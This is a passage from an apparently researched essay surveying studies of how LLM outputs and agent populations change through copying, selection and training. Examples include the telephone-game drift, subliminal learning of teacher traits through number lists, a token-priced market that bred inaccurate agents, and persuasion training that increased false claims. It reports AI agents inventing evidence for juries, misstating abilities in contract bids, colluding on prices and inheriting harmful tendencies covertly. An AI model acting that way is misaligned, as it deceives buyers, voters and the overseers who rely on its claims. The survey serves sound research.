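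Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains on a wider range of models. They gave six models 20 human texts and one of three tasks: to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it or to continue it. Each chain had 50 steps, and the team ran five chains for every combination of model, task and text, or 1,800 in all. To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the original:

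final value = I + s × initial value

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the whole chain many times would bring the predicted value to I / (1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose that texts with an initial positivity of 0 end at 0.3 on average, and texts with an initial positivity of 1 end at 0.5. Then I is 0.3 and s is 0.2, so the attractor lies at 0.375 and has a strength of 0.8. Because the method uses only averages, chains that ended up widely scattered around one value, whatever their starting point, would still count as strongly attracted to it.

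Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, had the strongest attractors (levels toward which texts drift as they are repeatedly copied) and quickly fell to near zero. Attraction was also stronger when the task gave models more freedom, so texts changed more when models continued them than when they rephrased them. Some models made texts longer and others made them shorter. Testing a single step could be misleading. When asked to take inspiration from a text, one model from the French company Mistral produced less toxic text than Meta's Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic.

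More recent models still show the effect. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about library repairs through a chain of 100 copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, each told to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They repeated this 100 times, and the final texts had about 50 words. They tracked 26 details, of which 8.8 survived on average, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but hedges, such as a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step.

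The models were told to share the important parts, so it is unsurprising that they dropped the rest. Another of the researchers' experiments is better evidence of an attractor. They wrote ten texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale of certainty from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps they had all moved to around 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest average had shrunk from 4.81 to 0.60. If the models were merely shortening texts by cutting the hedges, all the texts should have become more confident, but the confident ones became more cautious.

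Across the experiments, human readers found the final versions more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them. If readers also decide what to pass on, selection could favor the texts that have lost the most information.

Whether a chain involves selection also depends on whether one counts articles or details. Each article has one successor, so there is no selection among articles. But if the model drops a hedge and keeps the name of the city at every step, an analyst could describe the same chain as selection among details. Under either description, the model causes the loss, so a designer who wants to keep the hedges has to change the model or its instructions.

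Studies of iterated learning, in which each learner sees only what the previous learner produced, offer one explanation for such attractors. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), models of this process predict that a chain of learners will move toward what they already expect and away from the original evidence. Each learner fills gaps with its own expectations, and the next one cannot tell the additions from the evidence.

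### When language models rewrite programs

Language models also copy and modify designs. In some research systems, a model writes many variants of a program, a test picks the best ones, and the model modifies those. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed the test and accepted every valid program, to see what the model would do alone. They asked it to modify a small program that steers an agent around a grid, then to modify the result, and so on for 300 steps.

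The researchers counted two programs as the same structural form if they differed only in details such as whether the agent turns left or right. In 87% of 150 chains, the language model produced fewer than 20 forms in 300 steps, and the typical chain had about 10. A conventional method that replaces random parts of a program produced about 143 forms from the same starting points. Many of the model's chains ended up switching between a few programs. The researchers cite a similar result for images, in which 700 chains that alternated between describing a picture and drawing the description ended in 12 visual themes.

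Small changes in the instructions had large effects. The model produced an average of 140 forms when Gurkan and colleagues asked for "exploratory modifications", but only 1.7 when they asked for "a small mutation". The number of forms also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed with a single form in the most repetitive case, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225, although the team ran each of these combinations only once. The experiment used a tiny programming language, and models might vary more in a richer one.

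This copying bias can also affect a system that uses selection, because only the programs the model writes can be tested and selected. If the model keeps writing programs in the same ten forms, a better program with an eleventh form may never be tested, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the search has found the best design.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that the student can acquire traits of the teacher that do not appear in those outputs, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, on the rest. The student named the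 owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterward. Other traits also passed through numbers, including a tendency to give harmful answers.

The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same trained model, called the base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, and this slightly changes the numbers it writes. When the student learns to write similar numbers, it acquires nearly the same shift, which also represents love of the animal in the student because the two models share a base. Another model represents concepts differently, so training on the teacher's numbers does not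 teach it the same preference.

To test this, the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and students acquired almost none of the preference. They could also predict which traits would pass to students. In one model, adding the shift directly had no effect on its preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not acquire those preferences from numbers either.

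How much a student model picks up from its teacher depends heavily on how the developer trains it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats. When they adjusted all of a student's weights, it named the cat as its favorite 3% of the time. Developers often save money by leaving the weights alone and training a small add-on instead. With the smallest possible add-on, the student named the cat 87% of the time. The researchers suggest that a student with little room to change imitates the teacher in a simple way, such as by adopting its preference. Larger datasets also strengthened the effect.

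Transfer can occur without a shared base model, though Feng and colleagues found that it was weak. Preferences pass between models more readily in a related method that uses ordinary answers instead of numbers. But a careful reader can often find faint traces of the preference in those answers, which may explain the transfer.

The acquired preference can also depend heavily on the system prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the same system prompt as in training, the student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the 9% for a model without this training. A developer who tested the student only without the prompt could easily miss the preference.

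In subliminal learning, a student model inherits a trait from its teacher largely intact, and developers cannot detect this by reading the training data. The process involves neither selection nor a copying bias in the usual sense, but it gives correlated traits another way to spread. If a developer chooses a teacher because it is good at mathematics, the student may inherit the teacher's other habits from its worked solutions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often also pick up traits related to the teacher's, in clusters found across several models. Traits can also spread to another medium. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student trained on numbers to interpret the prompts of an image generator, which then drew the teacher's favorite animal more often.

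### Model wording in human speech and writing

People copy from language models too. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delves" suddenly became far more common than expected from earlier trends. From this excess, the researchers estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

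People whose writing contains words that chatbots favor may have pasted in a model's text, so speech is better evidence that people have adopted the words themselves. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024, later extended), analyzed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. Words that ChatGPT favors, including "delve" and "meticulous", became more frequent soon after its release. Some speakers were probably reading from scripts that a model had helped to write, but this is less likely in a podcast conversation. The study measures word use across many speakers and does not trace any one person's vocabulary to a chatbot.

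Developers train later models on papers, web pages and transcripts, so some wording from earlier models enters the training data as apparently human text. Copying bias can then build up over several generations of models, even if no developer trains directly on another model's output.

Selection by authors also affects which of ChatGPT's favored words spread. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after critics pointed it out in early 2024 as a sign of ChatGPT. Authors had apparently begun to edit it out or choose other outputs. Yet "significant", which ChatGPT also favors, kept spreading. Authors could remove a word only once they had noticed it, and "significant" is too ordinary in a scientific paper to stand out.

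### How a designer can correct the change

The right correction depends on which process caused the change. Suppose each model in a chain copies the previous model's text and moves its certainty a tenth of the way toward 4.4. A text that starts at 7.0 falls to 5.3 after ten copies. If an editor restores it to 7.0, it will fall to 5.3 again after ten more. Discarding the worst copies also helps only briefly, because the model will produce more like them. A lasting correction has to change how the copies are made, for example by changing the instruction or giving every model the original text.

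Removing a variant can work for longer under selection, because the variant stays gone until somebody makes a similar one. But developers have a reason to make another flattering assistant, for example, as long as users reward flattery. Both processes can happen at the same time, as when a developer trains a model on the answers users liked best.

A designer can separate the effects of copying from those of selection by running the copying without any selection, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their simulated market. Gurkan and colleagues recommend such a trial to anyone who plans to use a language model to generate program variants. It takes little compute compared with a full search.

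Subliminal learning calls for a different precaution, because filtering the data by content did not stop the student from picking up the teacher's preference for owls. Standard training methods can also strengthen the effect. A developer can reduce the risk by using a teacher with a different base model, but loses the convenience of building on its own previous model. Otherwise, the developer has to check the teacher for unwanted traits before training and test the student in many settings afterward.

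## A simulated market that selected for wrong answers

Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment included a trial without selection, so it shows both what a market did to a population of AI agents and what copying did by itself. The twenty agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new numbers each time. The experimenters turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work out a problem only in the text of its reply.

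All agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the token market, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and the experimenters then replaced it. They picked a parent at random from the five surviving agents with the highest profit per round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the parent's system prompt "with variation", which could mean adding or removing constraints or changing the framing. The first twenty prompts were rewritten from a two-sentence original that told the agent to submit a numeric answer.

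The agents and the model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payments or the possibility of bankruptcy. Agents also had no memory and received no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they could not adapt to the market by planning.

### How an agent went bankrupt

Suppose an agent starts by writing about 310 tokens per problem, a typical length, and gets two of its first five answers right. The table shows how its balance changes in each market.

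| Round | Answer | Tokens written | Balance in the accuracy market | Balance in the token market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 300 | 1,100 | 800 |
| 2 | Wrong | 280 | 700 | 620 |
| 3 | Right | 330 | 800 | 390 |
| 4 | Wrong | 290 | 400 | 200 |
| 5 | Wrong | 350 | 0 | −50 (bankrupt) |
| 6 | Wrong | 310 | −400 (bankrupt) | |

In the accuracy market, a right answer adds 100 units and a wrong one takes away 400, so an agent needs to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money in the long run. In the token market, an agent avoids losing money by writing no more than 100 tokens per answer. An agent that wrote 90 tokens per answer and was always wrong would earn 10 units a round in the token market and never go bankrupt, but it would go bankrupt after three rounds in the accuracy market.

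### Accuracy fell when agents paid for tokens

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with ten runs of a neutral version without payments or bankruptcy. The table shows the averages.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
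| Neutral version | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Every run of the token market ended with lower accuracy and shorter answers than any run of the accuracy market. The prompts show how this happened. By the last rounds, prompts in the token market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while one in the accuracy market told the agent to "Double-check your calculations".

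Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was still 0.78 among agents in the neutral version, so the link came from the model, not the payments. Token use and accuracy were therefore correlated traits, like the thoraxes and wings of the bugs on Lake Michigan.

Selection in the token market was also strong enough to remove most founding lineages. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from the same founder, out of an original twenty. An average of 1.3 lineages survived in the token market, compared with 6.7 in the neutral version, although the experimenters replaced about two agents per round in both. When one founder's descendants take over, other peculiarities of its prompt can spread too, even if they have no effect on profit. Because related agents resemble one another, Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run as one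 observation, leaving only ten per version.

### What the rewriting did without selection

Even in the neutral version, where agents were removed and chosen as parents at random, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points and answers grew longer. The likely reason is a copying bias, the model's tendency to add careful instructions when it rewrites a prompt.

The evidence for this bias is uncertain. Taken alone, the rise in accuracy is statistically significant, with a 0.039 probability that chance would produce a trend at least as strong. But the researchers made twelve such comparisons, and after correcting for this the probability was 0.117, which is not significant. Ten runs are too few to rule the bias out, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not claim to have done so.

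To isolate the effect of selection, the researchers compared each market's last round with the last round of the neutral version. Accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market and significantly lower in the token market, where answers were also significantly shorter. Answers in the accuracy market had become longer, but their length did not differ significantly from that in the neutral version. The researchers therefore attribute the first three changes to selection and leave open whether it caused the fourth.

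This comparison also changes which market seems to have had the larger effect. From the first round to the last, accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market and fell by 27 in the token market. Measured against the neutral version, the accuracy market ended only 27 points higher, while the token market ended 57 points lower. In the token market, selection apparently outweighed a copying bias that favored careful prompts, so the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation had opposite signs.

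The subtraction is approximate because the accuracy market replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round. The model therefore rewrote far fewer prompts there than in the neutral version and had fewer chances to raise accuracy through rewriting alone, so selection probably accounts for more than 27 points of the rise.

### Cooperation among agents that knew the rules

An earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), had no such neutral version. Groups of 12 agents played a donation game. Each agent began with 10 units, and in each of 12 rounds the experimenters paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair, the donor, could give up some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. A group becomes richest if everyone gives generously, but an individual can gain by keeping its units and accepting what others give. Before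 deciding, the donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, and how generous a few agents further back in the chain of donations had been.

Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before it played. After the game, the richer half survived, and new agents replaced the rest. The new agents saw the survivors' strategies and scores, and modified those strategies to write their own. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

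Agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, while those built on OpenAI's GPT-4o became less cooperative in all five runs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little reliable change. In the best run of each model, the average share that agents donated grew by 4.35% per generation with Claude and shrank by 1.65% with GPT-4o. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to start by donating 20%, while one in the tenth generation planned to start with 6%.

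Even with Claude, the result seemed to depend on how much the first generation gave away. On average, it gave away between 50% and 54% of its units in the three runs where cooperation took hold, and 44% and 47% in the two where it failed. Five runs are too few to locate a threshold, but the pattern resembles Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which an early lead decides the winner.

Generous agents may have spread because others rewarded them, which made them richer and helped them survive. Vallinder and Hughes found some sign of this in the best Claude run, but the effect looked weak. They also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model makes strategies slightly more generous each time it rewrites them, cooperation will rise even when survivors are chosen at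 random. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out this copying bias. They write that a proper test would compare new agents' strategies against a fixed background population.

The agents knew that they should collect as many units as possible and that only the best half would survive, so a new agent could also improve on the advice by reasoning about the game. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this complication by not telling their agents the payment rules.

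An arithmetic market that makes Claude Sonnet 4.6 inaccurate could affect another model differently. In the donation game, the survival rule was the same for every model, yet cooperation rose with one and fell with another. The models also diverged when Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend units to take units away from a recipient. Claude agents hardly ever used this punishment and became somewhat richer on average, while Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

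### When shorter answers reduce accuracy

The collapse in the token market depended on a task where the model needed to write out its reasoning, but longer reasoning does not always help. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how many tokens two reasoning models wrote before they answered. On 60 problems from a US mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-32B got 28.2% right with 500 tokens, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. In a separate set graded by difficulty, accuracy on the easiest problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens. With more tokens, models increasingly abandoned correct answers. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in accuracy across many studies.

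The effect of charging for tokens would therefore depend on how much agents write. If they write far more than a problem needs, selection for shorter answers would at first save money and might improve accuracy. If they already write too little, as the arithmetic agents did, accuracy would fall from the start. Selection for low cost would keep favoring shorter answers after accuracy began to fall, unless someone also paid for accuracy.

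Newer models can also solve more problems without written working (a chain of thought, or CoT). Ward, Gould and Woodruff report in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5.5, when made to answer immediately, correctly answers about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. For frontier models, that time has doubled about every year since 2019. A future model might multiply five-digit numbers correctly without written working, and a charge for tokens would then do no harm on this task. But buyers would presumably also give such a model harder problems, which it would still need written working to solve.

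### How often buyers would have to catch errors

The payments arguably guaranteed the result, since agents in the token market earned as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that the design resembles an ordinary evolutionary algorithm whose goal is profit. The experiment shows that a population of agents can become useless within 25 rounds even when nobody asks for wrong answers and no agent tries to cheat, but it does not measure how many real markets have such payments.

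Most real operators pay for tokens and also lose something when customers discover errors. Pilgrim and colleagues did not run a market with both charges, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Take a careful agent that is right 94% of the time and writes 443 tokens, and a terse one that is right 10% of the time and writes 160. Let c be the share of wrong answers that buyers catch, with a fine of 500 for each. The average profit per round is then:

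careful agent = 100 − 443 − 0.06 × 500c = −343 − 30c

terse agent = 100 − 160 − 0.90 × 500c = −60 − 450c

Both agents lose money, but the careful one loses less only if c, the share of errors that buyers catch, is greater than 283/420, or about 67%. With a fine of 5,000, buyers would need to catch only about 7% of the errors. Occasional checks can therefore protect accuracy when each discovered error costs the seller a lot, for example because a large customer leaves, but buyers would have to catch most errors if each one costs the seller little.

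### Where buyers fail to check

Surveys suggest that many users check too little to reach such a level. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13% said "always", and 24% said rarely or never. Some of those who didn't check trusted the system, and others said that checking would take up the time they had saved. About 11% of respondents said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, an approach that would miss any error that looks plausible.

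Other survey results are less favorable. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking it. The surveys used different questions, and all depend on self-reports. None measured what share of errors users catch.

Extra information from the AI system can make checking worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct. Those who also saw an explanation written by a language model worked faster than those who had only the document, but they relied more on the answers and were worse at spotting wrong ones. Passages retrieved from the document were a better compromise for simple checks.

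Buyers may also notice an error without being able to use that knowledge. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants learned after every decision whether it was correct, but the experimenters renewed the pool of systems each time, so nobody could avoid a particular bad system in the next round. Without other information, participants chose bad systems about as often as if they had picked at random.

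If buyers choose without regard to quality, a cheaper system can win on price alone. When participants in the experiment saw a label with each system's tested accuracy, they avoided many of the bad systems, even though a third of the bad ones had high scores. But when nine of the ten systems were bad, the label did not significantly raise participants' earnings. The experiment also did not let participants return to a seller that had served them well, which many real buyers can do.

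That protection is weakest for what economists call credence goods, such as medical advice or car repairs, where the buyer often cannot judge quality even afterward. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes how better-informed sellers can exploit customers in such markets. Legal or medical advice from an AI system can also be a credence good. Unlike a multiplication error, which a user can find in seconds with a calculator, a poor legal clause may do no visible harm for years.

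Programmers are in a better position because they can run the code they receive. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made several changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that affected several models, including the one from the arithmetic experiment. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two changes meant to save time or words. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, then restored the higher setting about a month later, after users complained. In April, it added a system prompt instruction that limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after adding it.

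In this episode the designers chose the shorter answers themselves, so it was not a case of selection. But it shows the same link between brevity and quality in a commercial product. Users noticed that something was wrong, but their complaints did not identify the cause, and Anthropic says the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

Anthropic could reverse the change by deleting a line, because it controlled the prompt and wanted satisfied customers. The same repair would fail in the token market. An agent with a careful prompt, writing 443 tokens per answer, would lose 343 units per round and go bankrupt in the third round, and its replacement would probably descend from a terse agent. Someone would have to change what the market pays for to restore accuracy there.

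## Models trained to win customers, voters and followers

In the token market, a seller earned as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. Shoppers and voters do compare competitors' offers, but often know only what the competitors tell them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences in that position. The models became more persuasive, but in most comparisons also made more false or harmful statements. The title refers to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that forces everyone to give up something they value.

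### How audience choices became training data

El and Zou used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements based on the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive, but also to keep pitches "true to the provided description", campaign statements faithful to the biography, and posts faithful to the facts.

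The model wrote competing messages about each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 audience members with short biographies, some borrowed from film characters such as Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Each audience member read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and then chose a message. The audience never saw the product description, the candidate's biography or the article, so it could not check the messages' claims.

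In one training method, rejection fine-tuning, the researchers discarded the message that lost the vote and trained the model to produce the winner. In the other, text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what all 20 audience members thought of the two messages.

The audience selected among messages rather than models. Each model went through one round of training, and no models were selected for a next generation, so the change came from learning within a single model. A company that repeated the procedure for every release would carry the audience's preferences from one model to the next.

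### Gains in votes and increases in harmful content

After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items. Two equally persuasive models would each win 50% of the time. GPT-4o separately checked every message for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Setting | Model | Win rate after training | False or unsupported claims, before and after | Other harmful content, before and after |
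|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% | |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% | |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | Populist language: 26.7%, 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% | Populist language: 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6%, 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0%, 1.4% |

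For elections and social media, any number that was not in the source counted as an unsupported claim. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a trained model wrote that 80 people had died. For sales, GPT-4o checked for unfair or deceptive business practices. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description named no material.

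El and Zou's abstract reports relative changes, which look more dramatic than absolute ones. Its "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, while the 14% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%.

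The sales result is weak. The 14% rise means GPT-4o flagged about 27 of Llama's 1,024 pitches on average after training, up from 23 before. It checked each set three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 pitches from the untrained model and 28, 26 and 26 from the trained one. There is much stronger evidence that training increased invented numbers in Qwen's posts, where the count rose from 16–18 posts to 48–50. Llama's posts had fewer invented numbers after training, even though they won more votes.

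El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographic facts such as age and income instead of biographies. The models again won more votes and, on average, used more deceptive marketing and populist language. But on average they did not invent more numbers in campaign statements, and they encouraged unsafe acts slightly less. The increase in populist language is also doubtful evidence that the models departed from what their designers intended, since such language isn't necessarily false and some candidates want it.

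El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so their experiment had no neutral version like the one in Pilgrim and colleagues' market. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might make it invent more details regardless of what the audience prefers, which would be a copying bias.

### Agents that bid for contracts

An agent can also learn by rewriting its own instructions while its weights stay the same. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 imaginary contracts. In one, a client with $5,000 wants an online shop within 14 days. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior one needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who compared their statements with their true profiles.

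After a session, one bidder reviewed the record and the result, then rewrote its instructions. In the version without any permission to deceive, agents misstated their abilities in 84% to 94% of sessions before this revision, depending on the model. False claims became more frequent after it. With GPT-5, the share of turns that contained one rose from 64% to 78%, and the win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

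The jump in wins is hard to interpret because, before the revision, the two bidders together won at most 12% of the contracts, even though the client was instructed to pick one of them. Ying and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

They also tried advising agents to win honestly, in a smaller test whose basic instructions permitted deception. The advice reduced the share of turns with a false claim to about 40%. But agents built on Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session, 5.3 to 5.4 compared with about 3.7 without the advice.

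Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is one that no rival strategy can displace once a population has adopted it. But their experiment had no population, and the agent revised its instructions only once. Like El and Zou's result, theirs shows a single agent learning.

### Agents that set prices

Sellers can also harm buyers without making false claims, by keeping prices high. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents set prices for competing products over 30 periods. The agents could see each other's prices but could not exchange messages. Both followed the same strategic advice, which a language model revised in three rounds after analyzing the results from four markets. The revised advice included keeping a steady discount relative to the rival, avoiding identical prices and raising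 prices when the rival did.

Tacit collusion occurs when sellers hold prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Tian's agents did this before any revision. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) similarly found that such agents quickly reach high prices by themselves. Tian's revisions did not significantly change total profit, but they made prices steadier and brought each agent's profit closer to the monopoly level.

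A single optimizer kept improving one text, so this was not selection in a population either. The optimizer also advised both sellers and aimed to raise their combined profit, so the setup was more like two rivals sharing a consultant than like competition. Selection could occur if firms tried many prompts and kept the most profitable. Fish and colleagues found that innocuous-looking phrases in the instructions substantially changed how far prices rose, so a firm could adopt a collusive prompt without realizing it.

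### Other tests of the effect

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) is a close test of El and Zou's idea, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward whatever earns a higher score. The score was based on how far the model moved the juror toward conviction. When jurors started out skeptical, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

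Logical argument was associated with large shifts in the juror's belief, but so were misrepresentation and invented evidence, and the score did not distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones. When Wei and colleagues listed acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt, the model at first used 6% to 14% fewer unacceptable ones, but this benefit faded during training. Subtracting points for each unacceptable tactic cut their number by more than half but made the model considerably less persuasive. The researchers also trained the model to recognize invented evidence. It learned to do this almost perfectly but still used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

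In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen similarly found that a small model trained to bargain for profit got better deals and became less honest. Other experiments found no clear effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of training toward business outcomes raised the deception rate by 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Wei and colleagues trained for twice as many steps, which may explain part of the difference. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether agents with falling revenue sent more misleading messages and found no such pattern, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

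### Reputation, law and real customers

El and Zou's simulated shoppers could not leave a bad review, demand a refund or sue. Some experiments have added such consequences. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested six wordings of an honesty instruction on competing merchant agents. Only a warning that described a penalty to the merchant's reputation cut fabrication substantially, and only in the stronger models. Even in those models, fabrication rates stayed at 43% and 48% when agents were under pressure to win.

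In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), deception almost disappeared among sellers under pressure from higher fees or debts when the market combined a reputation system with seller warrants, a form of guarantee. In a price war, however, deception was about as common as with reputation alone.

AI providers can also refuse to train models for these purposes. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the election data but accepted the data for sales and social media.

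El and Zou showed 38 real people pairs of pitches for 49 products, and the participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. But nobody spent any money, and the comparison does not show whether false claims helped the winning pitches.

Simulated customers may also be too easy to persuade. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated and real customers at the same points in sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service. After a pitch, 75% of the simulated customers kept considering the purchase, compared with 45% of the real ones. A model trained on simulated customers could therefore learn to apply more pressure than works on real customers.

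In a field trial, a model trained to sell made fewer unsupported claims than a general-purpose one. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to different sales agents or to none. One agent, Javo, had learned from commercial conversations, including which replies came before progress toward a purchase. Among visitors who started a chat, Javo's conversion rate (the share who bought, booked or became a qualified lead) was 21.6% higher than an agent built on GPT-5.2 achieved. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's turns and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's.

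Javo's training also included 34,000 examples that taught it limits, such as not making claims that aren't in the store's catalog. A version trained without these examples scored slightly higher on a sales benchmark (7.13 out of 10, compared with 7.01), but succeeded on fewer tasks in a test of serving customers within a store's policies (58%, compared with 73%). The low rate of false claims may therefore depend on these examples, but no website used the version without them. Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo and reports no independent statistical review.

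### Why sensible choices can reward false claims

El and Zou told the simulated shoppers in the prompt that they had come across two products, although both pitches described the same one. A shopper who wanted a silicone watch case therefore had good reason to choose the pitch that mentioned silicone.

Suppose 40 out of 100 cases are silicone, and the model always mentions this in its pitches for them. It also falsely describes some of the other 60 as silicone.

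| Cases falsely described as silicone | All cases described as silicone | Chance that the claim is true | Chance of silicone if the pitch does not mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43 | 93% | 0% |
| 30 | 70 | 57% | 0% |
| 54 | 94 | 43% | 0% |

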